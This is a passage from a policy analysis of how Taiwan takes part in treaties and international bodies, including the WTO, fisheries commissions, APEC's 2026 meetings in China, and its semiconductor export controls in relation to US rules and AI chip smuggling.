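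Taiwan also has no part in writing the rules. Over the past few years the IAEA has revised how it decides how often and how closely to inspect each country. According to the 2025 IAEA report, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped with part of the method, and agency staff explained the new procedure to 25 Board members and other interested members. The agency has yet to assess how to apply the procedure to countries whose agreements follow the older 1960s model. INFCIRC/158, which covers Taiwan, follows that model, so the assessment may change how inspectors work there. Taiwan's regulator can offer its views only through its expert in Vienna.

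## Trade, fisheries and ozone treaties: wording that avoids the question of statehood

Taiwan has a full vote at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and most of a member's rights in the commission that manages Pacific tuna, although it cannot vote on nuclear rules. Both treaties allow a second kind of member besides states. Taiwan joined as that kind of member, so nobody had to agree on whether it is a state.

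### A customs territory

Article XII of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* opens membership to states and to any "separate customs territory possessing full autonomy in the conduct" of its foreign trade. A customs territory is an area with its own tariffs and trade rules. Whether a government sets its own tariffs is a question of fact, and Taiwan's does. A note at the end of the agreement defines "country" to include customs territories that are members, so provisions about countries cover Taiwan without amendment.

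The phrase comes from the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, whose drafters were thinking of colonies that had their own tariffs. The Republic of China was an original party to GATT but withdrew in 1950, after it had lost the mainland. It returned as an observer in 1965 but lost observer status in 1971, when GATT's members followed the UN vote.

On 1 January 1990 Taiwan applied again to join GATT, this time as the "Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu" (Qin 1992, *GATT Membership for Taiwan*). These are the main islands that Taipei governs. By using a geographic name, Taiwan avoided claiming to be either China or a country called Taiwan.

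The clause did not obviously cover Taiwan. Hong Kong and Macao had entered GATT as customs territories through Britain and Portugal, which were responsible for them. SUNS (1992), a Geneva trade newsletter, reported that some GATT sources argued Taiwan could likewise enter only if the People's Republic was already a member. On that reading, every customs territory belongs to a member state, which in Taiwan's case would have been China. The WTO replaced GATT in 1995, and its agreement has no such requirement.

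### Nine years in the queue behind China

China at first opposed the application as a violation of its sovereignty. But it was also applying to "resume" China's original seat in GATT, and a working party had been discussing the terms since 1988. Those talks almost stopped after the Tiananmen killings of 1989.

Western governments wanted Taiwan's large economy to be bound by GATT's rules, and they negotiated over its application for more than two years. In September 1992 China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, announced that Beijing no longer objected to Taiwan as a customs territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Western Nations Open Way for Taiwan to Join GATT* (1992) attributed the change to China's apparent hope that governments eager to admit Taiwan would accept China first as part of the package. The newspaper also reported that the two sides had only just settled on the name "Chinese Taipei"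 for everyday use. China did benefit immediately, since GATT's members agreed to restart work on its application in return for considering Taiwan's, according to SUNS's *China Working Party Resumes, U.S. and EC Seek More Information* (1992).

On 29 September 1992, the chairman of the GATT Council, B. K. Zutshi, read out the terms for considering Taiwan's accession (SUNS, *GATT Council Establishes Working Party on Accession of "Chinese Taipeh"*, 1992). He said that everyone acknowledged there was only one China. The Council would adopt China's terms of entry before it examined Taiwan's. Taiwan's delegates would have the same form of representation as those of Hong Kong and Macao, and this would have no bearing on sovereignty.

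American officials expected Taiwan's accession to take about two years, but it took nine. Taiwan's government counts bilateral negotiations with 30 countries and more than 200 working-party meetings between 1994 and 2000. Taiwan settled most of its terms well before China did, but then had to wait. Ministers meeting in Doha approved China's entry on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan's the next day, in the WTO's *Accession of the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu* (2001).

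The one-day gap between the decisions on China and Taiwan was useful to both sides. Beijing got the order it had asked for, and ministers decided on Taiwan before China had a vote or any other right of a member. A new member joins only 30 days after it accepts its terms, so China did not become a member until December.

In December 1996, before it joined the WTO, Taiwan became an original participant in the Information Technology Agreement. Its members abolished tariffs on computers, chips and similar goods, which included Taiwan's most important export. The agreement was open to customs territories still negotiating to join the WTO, and it would take effect only if participants accounted for about 90 per cent of world trade in these goods. Such a threshold gives participants a reason to include a large producer, whether or not they recognise it as a state.

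### What full membership gives

Taiwan has one vote in the WTO, like every other member. Members nearly always decide by consensus, so Taiwan can also block a decision by objecting. It pays dues and has the same obligations to every other member as they have to it.

Taiwan can also bring disputes at the WTO. It challenged India's tariffs on phones and other technology products, as did the EU and Japan, and WTO panels issued reports in all three cases on 17 April 2023, according to the WTO's *Chinese Taipei (customs territory)*. The panel in Taiwan's case found against India on most points. In December 2025 Taiwan began another case, over Canadian restrictions on steel imports, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Taiwan launches WTO complaint over Canadian steel tariffs* (2025).

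Winning a WTO case achieves less than it used to, because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the ruling unresolved, as India did in cases won by the EU and Japan. In the case Taiwan won, India and Taiwan repeatedly agreed to postpone the ruling's adoption while they negotiated.

Membership also gives Taiwan legal rights against China. Under Article XIII, a member can refuse to apply the WTO agreements to a newcomer if it gives notice before ministers approve the newcomer's terms. Neither Beijing nor Taipei did so in 2001, so the agreements apply between them. Neither has taken a case against the other as far as a ruling, even though China has banned Taiwanese pineapples and other farm goods and Taiwan still bars many Chinese products. In a case, Beijing would have to face Taiwan as an equal before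 a panel, and Taipei has its own trade barriers to defend.

The 1992 terms have also led to later disputes. In 2003 the WTO's director-general, Supachai Panitchpakdi, suggested that Taiwan rename its permanent mission in Geneva to match the offices of Hong Kong and Macao, but Taiwan refused. Taiwan's WTO membership survived both this dispute and the one over travel documents in Cameroon in 2026, because neither Beijing nor a host government can cancel it.

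### Fishing entities

Taiwan has one of the world's largest tuna fleets. On the high seas, a boat is normally subject only to the authority of the government that registered it, so other governments cannot protect tuna stocks there unless Taipei regulates its boats.

The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement also applies, with the necessary changes, to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas". The agreement does not define the term further, and in practice it means Taiwan. But Taiwan could not sign, because the UN Secretary-General is the depositary.

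The convention that set up the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission went further. The commission's members manage waters that produce more than half of the world's tuna catch. Taiwan took part in the negotiations, which ended in Honolulu in September 2000. The conference adopted the text by a vote, and China abstained.

Under Annex I of the convention, a fishing entity joins by delivering a written instrument to the depositary, New Zealand, agreeing "to be bound by the regime established by this Convention". The agreement takes effect 30 days later. The entity then has the same duties as a member state and takes part in the commission's work, including its decisions. It can withdraw on a year's notice. Taiwan delivered its instrument in November 2004, the same month China joined.

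The instrument binds Taiwan without making it a "contracting party". The resulting disadvantages are small compared with having a vote on catch limits. The commission elects its chair and vice-chair from the contracting parties, so a Taiwanese delegate cannot hold either post. Disputes that involve a fishing entity go to arbitration under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, whereas states use the procedures in the Fish Stocks Agreement. The annex's provisions apply only for the purposes of the convention, so Taiwan cannot cite them as a precedent elsewhere.

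Taiwan's position in other tuna bodies varies a good deal, though its fleet fishes in all the main oceans.

| Body | Who may join under its founding text | Taiwan's position |
|---|---|---|
| Western and Central Pacific (2000) | States and fishing entities | Member of the commission, with a vote |
| Southern bluefin tuna (1993) | States | Votes in an "Extended Commission" that members created for the purpose in 2001 |
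| Atlantic (1966) | Members of the UN or its agencies | For decades a "cooperating" outsider with a quota but no vote; members adopted an amendment for fishing entities in 2019 |
| Indian Ocean (1993) | Members of the UN's food agency, and some other states | Taiwanese attend as invited experts |

The southern bluefin arrangement is the most inventive of these. An Extended Commission does the same work as the original commission, and its decisions stand unless the original overrules them. Taiwan joined the Extended Commission through an exchange of letters. Members did not have to amend the treaty, which would have required every member's parliament to ratify the change.

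Taiwan had no vote in the Atlantic commission but was still subject to its penalties. In 2005 the commission cut Taiwan's quota for bigeye tuna by about 70 per cent for the following year, because Taiwanese boats had disguised where they caught their fish. Taiwan scrapped part of its fleet and tightened supervision. The penalty was hard to ignore because Japan, which buys much of this tuna, cooperated with the commission.

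### The ozone treaty and outsiders who comply

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has no membership category for Taiwan. But its drafters thought hard about non-members, because if members stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then used in refrigerators and spray cans, factories could move to countries that had not joined.

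Article 4 therefore requires members to restrict trade with any "State not party to this Protocol". Members had to ban CFC imports from such states starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. They then extended the import ban to products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. They also considered extending it to goods made with CFCs but not containing any. That would have hurt Taiwan badly, because electronics factories used a CFC to clean circuit boards. In 1993 members decided this was not feasible.

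Paragraph 8 of the same article lets members trade normally with a non-party if a meeting of the members finds that it fully complies with the protocol's limits and has submitted data to prove it. A government can therefore gain a member's trading rights without signing the protocol.

To meet that standard, Taiwan followed the timetable for developed countries, ended its production and import of CFCs in 1996, and reported its consumption to the protocol's secretariat. China, which the protocol classes as a developing country, had until 2010 to phase out CFCs.

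The exemption did not quite fit Taiwan, because it too refers to a "State". Members would have implied that Taiwan was a state if they had formally found it compliant, while treating it as part of China would have let it claim China's slower timetable. They seem never to have ruled on Taiwan by name, and trade went on. Taiwan kept its markets by meeting a stricter deadline than China's, under rules it had no vote on. The arrangement worked because imports and consumption of CFCs are fairly easy to count and because Taiwan's exporters had a lot to lose.

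### The wildlife sanctions of 1994

Taiwan fared worse under CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, because only states could join. The UN Secretary-General's practice was not an obstacle, since Switzerland is the depositary.

In the early 1990s, shops in Taiwan sold rhinoceros horn and tiger bone for traditional medicine, and campaigners filmed the sales. An American law, the Pelly Amendment, allows the president to restrict imports from a country whose citizens undermine an international programme to protect wildlife, even if the country does not belong to that programme. In September 1993 the US interior secretary, Bruce Babbitt, named China and Taiwan under this law.

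In April 1994 President Clinton announced a ban on wildlife products from Taiwan, which took effect that August. He was the first president to impose sanctions under the Pelly Amendment. The ban covered goods such as reptile-skin shoes, coral jewellery and aquarium fish, worth roughly US$25 million a year. These were a tiny part of Taiwan's exports, but the ban was a considerable embarrassment. Taiwan's legislature raised the penalties for illegal trade in October, and Clinton lifted the ban in June 1995.

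How much of this resulted from Taiwan's exclusion is debatable. Taiwan did have a trade in horn and bone, and had been slow to act against it. Babbitt also named China, a CITES member since 1981, so membership did not guarantee good enforcement. But Clinton spared China, saying it had made more progress. Critics suspected that he was also reluctant to start another quarrel with Beijing.

Exclusion probably made it harder for Taiwan to defend itself. Taiwan had no seat on the CITES committee that criticised its record, and no regular access to the training and notices that members' customs officers received. It was still waiting to join GATT, so it could not challenge the ban there. A complaint might have had a chance, because GATT panels in 1991 and 1994 found against American tuna bans meant to protect dolphins. However, GATT's members never adopted those findings.

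### APEC's member economies

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum founded in 1989, avoids the question of statehood by calling all 21 of its members "economies". They decide by consensus, and their decisions are not binding.

China, Taiwan and Hong Kong joined the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum at the same time in 1991. South Korea, that year's host, negotiated a memorandum of understanding under which Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei". Beijing accepted Taiwan's participation as one of the concessions it made to end the diplomatic isolation that had followed the Tiananmen crackdown. By custom, Taiwan's president does not attend the annual leaders' meeting and sends an envoy instead, usually a former official or a business executive.

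The APEC host issues the invitations, which matters most when the host is China. 謝 (2026), in *中國以電郵邀台出席APEC峰會 外交部表達嚴正抗議*, recalls that in 2001 Beijing faxed Taiwan its notice and refused Taiwan's chosen envoy, the former vice-president Li Yuan-zu, and that Taiwan stayed away from the leaders' meeting. In 2014, when Ma Ying-jeou was president, a Chinese official delivered the invitation in person.

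### The 2026 meetings in China

China's third turn as APEC host came in 2026, and Taiwan began negotiating with China as soon as it sought the role in late 2024. According to 三立新聞網's *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例* (2026), the first question was whether Taiwan would agree to China as host. A member of the delegation told the broadcaster that Taiwan then had two aims, equal treatment and the personal safety of its delegates in China. The two sides held 17 rounds of talks, although Beijing officially has no contact with Lai's government.

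China's pressure started before the main meetings. Focus Taiwan's *China delayed Taiwan's 1st major APEC fund in 10 years* (2026) reports that Taiwan set up an APEC fund for health care in ageing societies in late May, after months of Chinese obstruction.

Taiwan's deputy digital minister, Hou Yi-hsiu, led its delegation to the digital and AI ministerial meeting in Chengdu on 23 July and described Taiwan's experience there, according to 中央社's *數發部出席APEC數位及AI部長會議 盼深化區域合作* (2026). Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026) reports that all parties agreed to the statement, so Taiwan has joined an intergovernmental statement on AI at a meeting in China. The points Xinhua highlighted were computing infrastructure, the modernisation of traditional industries and digital tools for small firms. These concern economic development rather than testing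 frontier models or counting chips.

In September China kept Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, out of a meeting on small businesses in Guangzhou, for what a Taiwanese official called political reasons, but it admitted the labour minister, Hung Sun-han, to a meeting in Nanjing. Hung's was the first visit to China by a minister in Lai's government, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan minister makes rare trip to China for APEC event* (2026). He said on his return that he had had the same rights as other members and had met no "downgrading" (Focus Taiwan, *Labor minister says no 'downgrading' at China APEC meeting*, 2026). China could apparently choose which ministers to admit, even though every economy is entitled to send one.

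China and Taiwan could each describe Taiwan's attendance at the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in their own terms. The invitation arrived by email. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, protested but said that Taiwan would not give up its right to attend. A Chinese spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, replied that Taiwan could come if it followed the one-China principle, the APEC memorandum and established practice (Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026)). Taiwan's government asked for a written guarantee of equal treatment. AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026) reports that President Lai then said Taiwan was taking part on an "equal basis", and that his spokesperson rejected any "unilateral political conditions".

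Lai's envoy was Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer, who had also been envoy in 2007. Reuters' *Taiwan’s APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026) reported that before leaving, he called Taiwan an indispensable partner in the AI industry and promised to go "with a smile". He attended on 18 and 19 November and returned safely. webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026) reported that more than 400 Taiwanese representatives from over 25 ministries and agencies went to APEC meetings in China over the year.

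Taipei insists that the email and Kung's exclusion set no precedent. That may be optimistic, since the 2001 fax looks very much like a precedent. Still, Beijing did not shut Taiwan out of the forum the way it has shut it out of the World Health Assembly. Excluding a full member would have annoyed other governments shortly before Xi Jinping hosted their leaders, and several of those governments had told China that Taiwan should attend every meeting.

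### Why these bodies let Taiwan in

Timing seems to explain Taiwan's voting rights in fisheries commissions better than its importance does. The same Taiwanese companies catch tuna in the Atlantic and the Pacific, and other governments need their cooperation in both oceans. Yet Taiwan got a vote in the Pacific commission at once and spent decades without one in the Atlantic commission. The Atlantic treaty dates from 1966 and ties membership to the UN, while the Pacific negotiators wrote a new treaty after the term "fishing entity" had come into use. Several of the island states at those negotiations also recognised Taipei.

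China wanted to join GATT and APEC, so the existing members could ask for concessions on Taiwan in return. Members have much less leverage once China has joined, particularly where it can block a consensus. If Taiwan had first applied to the WTO in 2002, just after China became a member, it would probably still be waiting. Drafters who want similar wording in an AI treaty would therefore do best to include it in the first text, before China joins.

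A treaty's need to cover a large producer does not by itself earn that producer a seat. Other governments needed Taiwan to stop using CFCs and selling rhinoceros horn, and they got this by restricting trade or threatening to. They were more willing to let Taiwan take part when they wanted something they could not easily get through pressure alone, such as lower tariffs across a whole economy or daily control over fishing boats far out at sea.

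## Chip export controls: how much leverage Taiwan has

Taiwan can control its exports without anyone's permission, and it has a working system for doing so. It belongs to none of the four groups in which governments agree on controls for weapons-related goods, but it has written their lists into its own law, much as it does with ICAO's aviation standards. This system gives Taiwan limited bargaining power, because the United States already decides who may buy most of the AI chips that Taiwan makes.

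### Control lists without membership

The groups cover chemical and biological weapons (the Australia Group), missiles (the Missile Technology Control Regime), nuclear supplies (the Nuclear Suppliers Group) and conventional arms (the Wassenaar Arrangement). Wassenaar also covers dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses, so it is the group that matters for chips. None of the groups is based on a treaty. Members agree on a list of goods by consensus, and each government then requires a licence to export them under its own law.

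Members also admit newcomers by consensus. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so it cannot vote on Taiwan's admission to the other three. Russia could block Taiwan in Wassenaar and the missile regime, but neither country belongs to the Australia Group. Most of its members are on good terms with Taipei, but they have presumably preferred not to raise the question of Taiwan's statehood.

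The lists are public, so Taiwan can adopt them without being a member. *Taiwan Export Control Information*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, describes the steps Taiwan took. In January 2004 Taiwan introduced a "catch-all" control, under which an exporter may need a permit even for an unlisted product if the buyer or the intended use is suspicious. In January 2009 it adopted the EU's lists of dual-use and military goods. The dual-use list already combines what the four groups have agreed, so Taiwan could adopt it all at once.

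The legal basis is the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019). Article 13 bars the export of "strategic high-tech goods" without a permit and has the ministry announce which goods and destinations it restricts. The ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023) require exporters to declare the end user and end use, keep their records for five years and produce them on demand. If the goods originally came from a country that requires its approval for re-export, the exporter must submit that approval too, so Taiwanese officials help enforce other governments' rules.

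Penalties depend heavily on the destination. Under Article 27, a person who ships listed goods to a "restricted region" without a permit faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$3 million, about US$92,500. For any other destination, Article 27-2 provides only administrative penalties: a fine of up to the same amount, a ban on trading for up to a year, or the loss of the exporter's registration. The maximum fine is less than the price of one server with eight of Nvidia's best chips, which costs several hundred thousand dollars.

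Taiwan stopped treating most unlicensed high-tech exports to China as a crime. Shih (2012), in *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list*, reported that Ma Ying-jeou's government was about to make this change, keeping criminal liability only for 12 types of item related to chip-making equipment. At the time, Taipei was improving relations with Beijing, and the smuggling of AI servers had not yet begun.

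Wassenaar did not supply a rule on AI chips that Taiwan could copy. Russia has blocked most new entries since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the United States and its allies have adopted their newer controls outside the group. Taiwan has begun to follow these too. In November 2025, the Taipei Times reported, the economy ministry opened a 60-day preview of 18 additions to its export control list. The additions cover advanced 3D printing, advanced semiconductor equipment and quantum computers, but not AI processors.

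### How American law reaches Taiwan's fabs

American export law would not ordinarily cover a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan and ships to Shanghai. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends the law to such chips if they meet two conditions.

One condition is that the fab used certain American technology or software, or machines that are a product of American technology. Nearly every advanced fab meets this condition, because the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make equipment that is hard for any fab to do without. The other condition is that either the chip's performance exceeds a threshold and its destination is a restricted country such as China, or the buyer is on BIS's Entity List, a list of foreign companies and institutions to which sales require a licence.

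When a sale meets both conditions, the seller needs a licence from BIS even if the chip never enters the United States. A company that sells without one risks fines and prosecution. For a fab, the worst risk is losing access to American machines, spare parts and engineers.

BIS extended the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in May 2020. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and sent its last shipment that September, although Huawei had been its second-largest customer. In October 2022 BIS applied the same method to AI chips for anyone in China. *The Security Architecture of the Taiwan-US Trade Deal* (2026), by the law professor Ching-Fu Lin, analyses the rule but wrongly dates its use against TSMC's sales to Huawei to 2022.

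Washington can also reopen a market. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor, which TSMC makes, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Taiwan's government had no formal part in that decision or in those of 2020 and 2022.

### Chips for Huawei and the 2025 listing

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a processor die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuit, before packaging) made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI product. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying Sophgo once the match came to light. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The think tank CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies through front companies, enough for about a million of Huawei's most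 powerful AI chips at the time.

TSMC had received a design file and a customer's name, but it could not tell from them who would end up with the chips. A private laboratory exposed the problem after the chips had shipped. In January 2025, BIS responded with a rule for fabs that presumes an advanced chip above a certain size is a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company vouches that it is not. The rule also requires fabs to report to BIS on some customers. Taiwanese companies therefore already send BIS the kind of information that an AI agreement might need, under American law and without a treaty.

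That June, Taiwan's government put Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on its own list of restricted entities, which bars Taiwanese firms from dealing with them without official permission. Washington had been telling Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. A Chinese spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves" with the United States.

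The listing changed little for TSMC, because American rules had already barred it from supplying Huawei directly for almost five years. It mattered more to smaller Taiwanese companies. Bloomberg had found some of them helping to build Huawei-linked chip plants in southern China. In August 2026 a Taiwan-based researcher urged the government to review the companies that Washington had listed before 2022 and add any missing from Taiwan's own list, but not to adopt every American listing automatically, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026).

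### What Taiwan promised in February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the two unofficial offices signed AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade between the United States of America and Taiwan*. For Taiwan's territory, the text borrows the customs-territory name under which it joined the WTO. Most of it deals with matters such as beef, cars and tariffs, but Article 5.2 would make Taiwan:

- align its export controls with American ones, "particularly" the Foreign Direct Product Rule on semiconductors;
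- adopt further measures to stop advanced chips and computers from reaching China, Russia, North Korea or Iran;
- prosecute export-control violations and smuggling as crimes, as well as punishing them administratively;
- extend its catch-all control from weapons of mass destruction to national security in general, and apply controls to know-how as well as goods.

The article also tells Taiwan to work "through existing multilateral export control regimes", none of which has admitted it.

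Ching-Fu Lin welcomes the agreement because Taiwan and the United States had relied too much on one company, TSMC, to obey American rules. The agreement would make both governments responsible for enforcement. That would be an improvement if it happens, since a company cannot arrest violators. But Taiwan would be aligning itself with whatever controls the United States has in force. If a future president loosened them, Taiwan could hardly maintain the stricter controls alone.

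One paragraph of Article 5.2 could complicate AI safety work. In it, Taiwan promises not to enter "any agreements, partnerships, or other similar arrangements" on science and technology, including AI, with the authorities of countries of concern. The drafters probably had research partnerships in mind, but the literal wording could also cover a joint technical programme with Beijing to test models or check chips. A future AI agreement that included both Taiwan and Beijing would then need an exception.

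In return, Taiwan got a 15 per cent ceiling on American tariffs and the most favourable treatment for its chips under Section 232, the American law on national-security tariffs, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets* (2026). Japan, South Korea and the EU had negotiated the same 15 per cent. Even the ceiling is not firm, because Article 7.4 lets both sides impose extra tariffs for economic or national security.

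The agreement takes effect only after each side notifies the other that it has finished its internal procedures. Ching-Fu Lin wrote in March that the agreement still needed approval from the Legislative Yuan, Taiwan's parliament, where opposition parties hold a majority. Either side can then leave on six months' notice. The United States may also terminate it if Taiwan signs a new bilateral trade agreement with China.

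### The gap in Taiwan's criminal law

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Taiwanese officials were considering much stricter limits on AI chip sales to China. The report, published in The Straits Times as *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026), relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said the limits would cover every customer in China, not just blacklisted companies, and would probably apply to chips above a performance threshold, as the American limits do.

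The plan was meant to close a gap in Taiwanese law. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but exporting them to China without authorisation was not a crime. Officials could warn a seller that it might be breaking American rules, but prosecutors had to find some other offence to charge. When they made the first known detentions of suspected AI chip smugglers, in May 2026, the charge was falsifying documents.

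Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin confirmed to Bloomberg in October that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list, which would make unauthorised shipment to China a crime under the Foreign Trade Act, but he gave no start date, according to 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* quotes him as saying that some of Taiwan's measures would "correspond to American ones" because of its promises in the trade agreement. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that in November the ministry was still planning how to align its rules with the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

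Article 13's wording lets the ministry decide which goods and destinations to restrict, so it could probably close most of the gap by announcement. The delay therefore looks political. Taipei and Washington had details to settle, and Taiwanese companies have a lot to lose in China. Chips and other electronic components make up more than 80 per cent of what Taiwan sells there, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026). In the same article, the Taiwanese economist Wu Chia-hsun warns that Taiwanese engineers based in Shanghai could face prosecution or restrictions on leaving the country under Chinese rules that took effect in April and allow retaliation against foreign sanctions.

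### Servers sent through third countries

Smugglers moving restricted servers from Taiwan to China usually declare a buyer in a country where the sale is legal and then forward the machines. In the May case, investigators suspected that at least one batch had gone to Japan and then Hong Kong. Prosecutors mentioned neither Japan nor the suspicion that a batch had got through in their press release, so Taipei was apparently not eager to publicize the problem.

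In August prosecutors charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and of the American server maker Super Micro, with using false paperwork to send 74 servers to China through Japan and Indonesia. Customs officers had stopped another 56, according to *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers* (Stan, 2026). The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips, normally eight to a machine, so the 74 held about 590. That is a small fraction of what a frontier training run needs. Larger numbers have probably got through by other routes. Ching-Fu Lin describes a March 2026 US indictment over US$2.5 billion worth of servers, which would be several thousand machines. One of the three defendants in that case was a Taiwanese national working in Super Micro's Taiwan office.

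On 6 December 2026 the economy ministry said it was working with American authorities on further cases and that several were already before prosecutors. It had held 18 sessions that year to remind companies of Taiwanese and foreign export rules. Two days earlier, Nvidia had disclosed that it was re-examining some shipments in Taiwan for compliance with American law and that its board was investigating possible violations. Taiwan's main stock index fell 5.1 per cent on the next trading day.

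The United States has meanwhile moved to tighten its own chip export rules for Southeast Asia, but reports differ on whether the change is in force. Stan reports that since 19 November exporters have needed an American licence to send certain advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. 商傳媒 describes a draft under which the licence would depend on where the chip's designer is based. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, which gets 20 to 25 per cent of its server business from Southeast Asia, has held back some orders for the region while it waits for licences.

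The legal position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Permits for goods on Taiwan's control list, with prison for unauthorised exports to restricted regions | Law |
| Official permission for dealings with Huawei and SMIC | In force since June 2025 |
| American licences for Taiwan-made AI chips sold to China | In force since October 2022, under US law |
| AI chips and servers on Taiwan's control list, with prison for unauthorised shipment to China | Confirmed as a plan in October 2026, no start date |
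| Taiwanese rules aligned with the Foreign Direct Product Rule | Promised in the February 2026 agreement, still in preparation |
| Catch-all control for national security in general | Promised in the same agreement; needs changes to the law |

Until the ministry changes the list, Taiwan's courts can punish the forged documents in a smuggling case more easily than the smuggling.

### Who can withhold what

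People often talk about Taiwan's leverage over chips as if it all belonged to the government in Taipei. Much of it belongs to others.

Taiwan's government can legally block exports, and it owns about 6 per cent of TSMC. But chips, servers and other electronics make up most of Taiwan's exports, and their largest buyer is the United States, which is also Taiwan's main arms supplier. A general halt in exports would damage both Taiwan's economy and its most important ally.

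TSMC decides which customers get scarce capacity and what they pay, but it has little reason to use that power for Taiwan's diplomacy. Foreign investors hold most of its shares, and North American customers provide about three-quarters of its revenue. It also has to obey American export law to keep its machines running.

Washington has the most leverage. It can block a chip sale with a licence rule, cut a fab off from American equipment, or tax the chips the fab makes. After 2020 it used licence rules to block TSMC's sales to Huawei, which cost TSMC revenue, and Taipei did not resist.

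The equipment makers could also halt production. Taiwan has no substitute for ASML's most advanced machines, or for many of the chemicals and tools from Japan. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely if China invaded. But these companies need export licences from the Dutch and Japanese governments, which American officials have repeatedly pressed to tighten their rules.

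In *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, the political scientist Liu writes that Taiwan runs the most strategically sensitive factories in the chip supply chain but "does not control many chokepoints". The "silicon shield" is the idea that other countries will protect Taiwan because they need its chips. In Liu's view, this protection depends on Taiwan staying politically aligned with the United States and complying with American export controls. If he is right, Taiwan cannot use its chips as leverage against Washington without weakening the protection they are supposed to provide.

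Taipei controls entry to the fabs. The Foreign Direct Product Rule lets BIS demand records and refuse licences, but it doesn't give American inspectors a right to enter plants in Taiwan. Article 24 of the Foreign Trade Act already lets Taiwan's own officials inspect exporters and forbids companies from refusing. Taiwan could offer inspection access to a future AI agreement without withholding chips from customers.

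### Chip restrictions on South Africa

Taiwan has openly tried to use chips as leverage in a diplomatic dispute at least once. South Africa, which recognises Beijing, had been pressing Taiwan since 2024 to move its unofficial embassy from Pretoria, the administrative capital, to Johannesburg, and in 2025 South Africa unilaterally downgraded the office's name. On 23 September 2025, Taiwan announced that exports of 47 kinds of chip product to South Africa would need prior approval, and said that South Africa had harmed Taiwan's national and public security.

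Two days later Taiwan suspended the plan. Its foreign ministry said South Africa had asked for talks. The Straits Times reports that foreign minister Lin Chia-lung then said Taiwan did not want to "weaponise" semiconductors but would have to respond if others harmed its interests.

South Africa had been treating the move as settled and now offered to talk, which a supporter of the restrictions could call a success, but it had not agreed to leave the office where it was. The restrictions had not taken effect, so nobody learned how much they would have hurt. They would probably not have hurt much, because South Africa buys few chips directly from Taiwan and could have bought many of them through distributors elsewhere. Its foreign ministry also pointed out that South Africa supplies platinum-group metals that chipmakers need.

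Taiwan's law would have made a long campaign difficult. The Foreign Trade Act lets the economy ministry restrict trade with a particular country on security grounds, but the ministry must send the measure to the Legislative Yuan for ratification within a month. A president without a majority there could not count on ratification.

South Africa had little to do with Taiwan's chip industry and no part in its defence, so few countries would have been safer for Taiwan to confront. Taiwan still backed off after two days, so it seems unlikely to hold out against the EU or Japan over a seat in an AI safety body.

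### Whether chips buy diplomatic standing

Taiwan usually presents its chips as a reason to work with it. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026), a Reuters report from the SEMICON Taiwan trade show in Taipei that September, describes President Lai Ching-te speaking at two events in one day and crediting the island's strength in chips to democracy and the rule of law. Deputy foreign minister Francois Wu said at the French pavilion, "We use technology to connect with the world, not to control it". The European Commission sent an official to seek Taiwanese investment.

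Taiwan's near-monopoly on advanced chips has not prevented it from losing formal standing. Over the past decade, TSMC pulled ahead of its rivals and AI made its products more valuable, but the number of governments that recognise Taiwan fell from 22 in 2016 to 12, and its invitations to the World Health Assembly stopped. These losses should not be blamed on the chips, since the governments that switched recognition were mostly small buyers of advanced chips and Beijing offered them other things.

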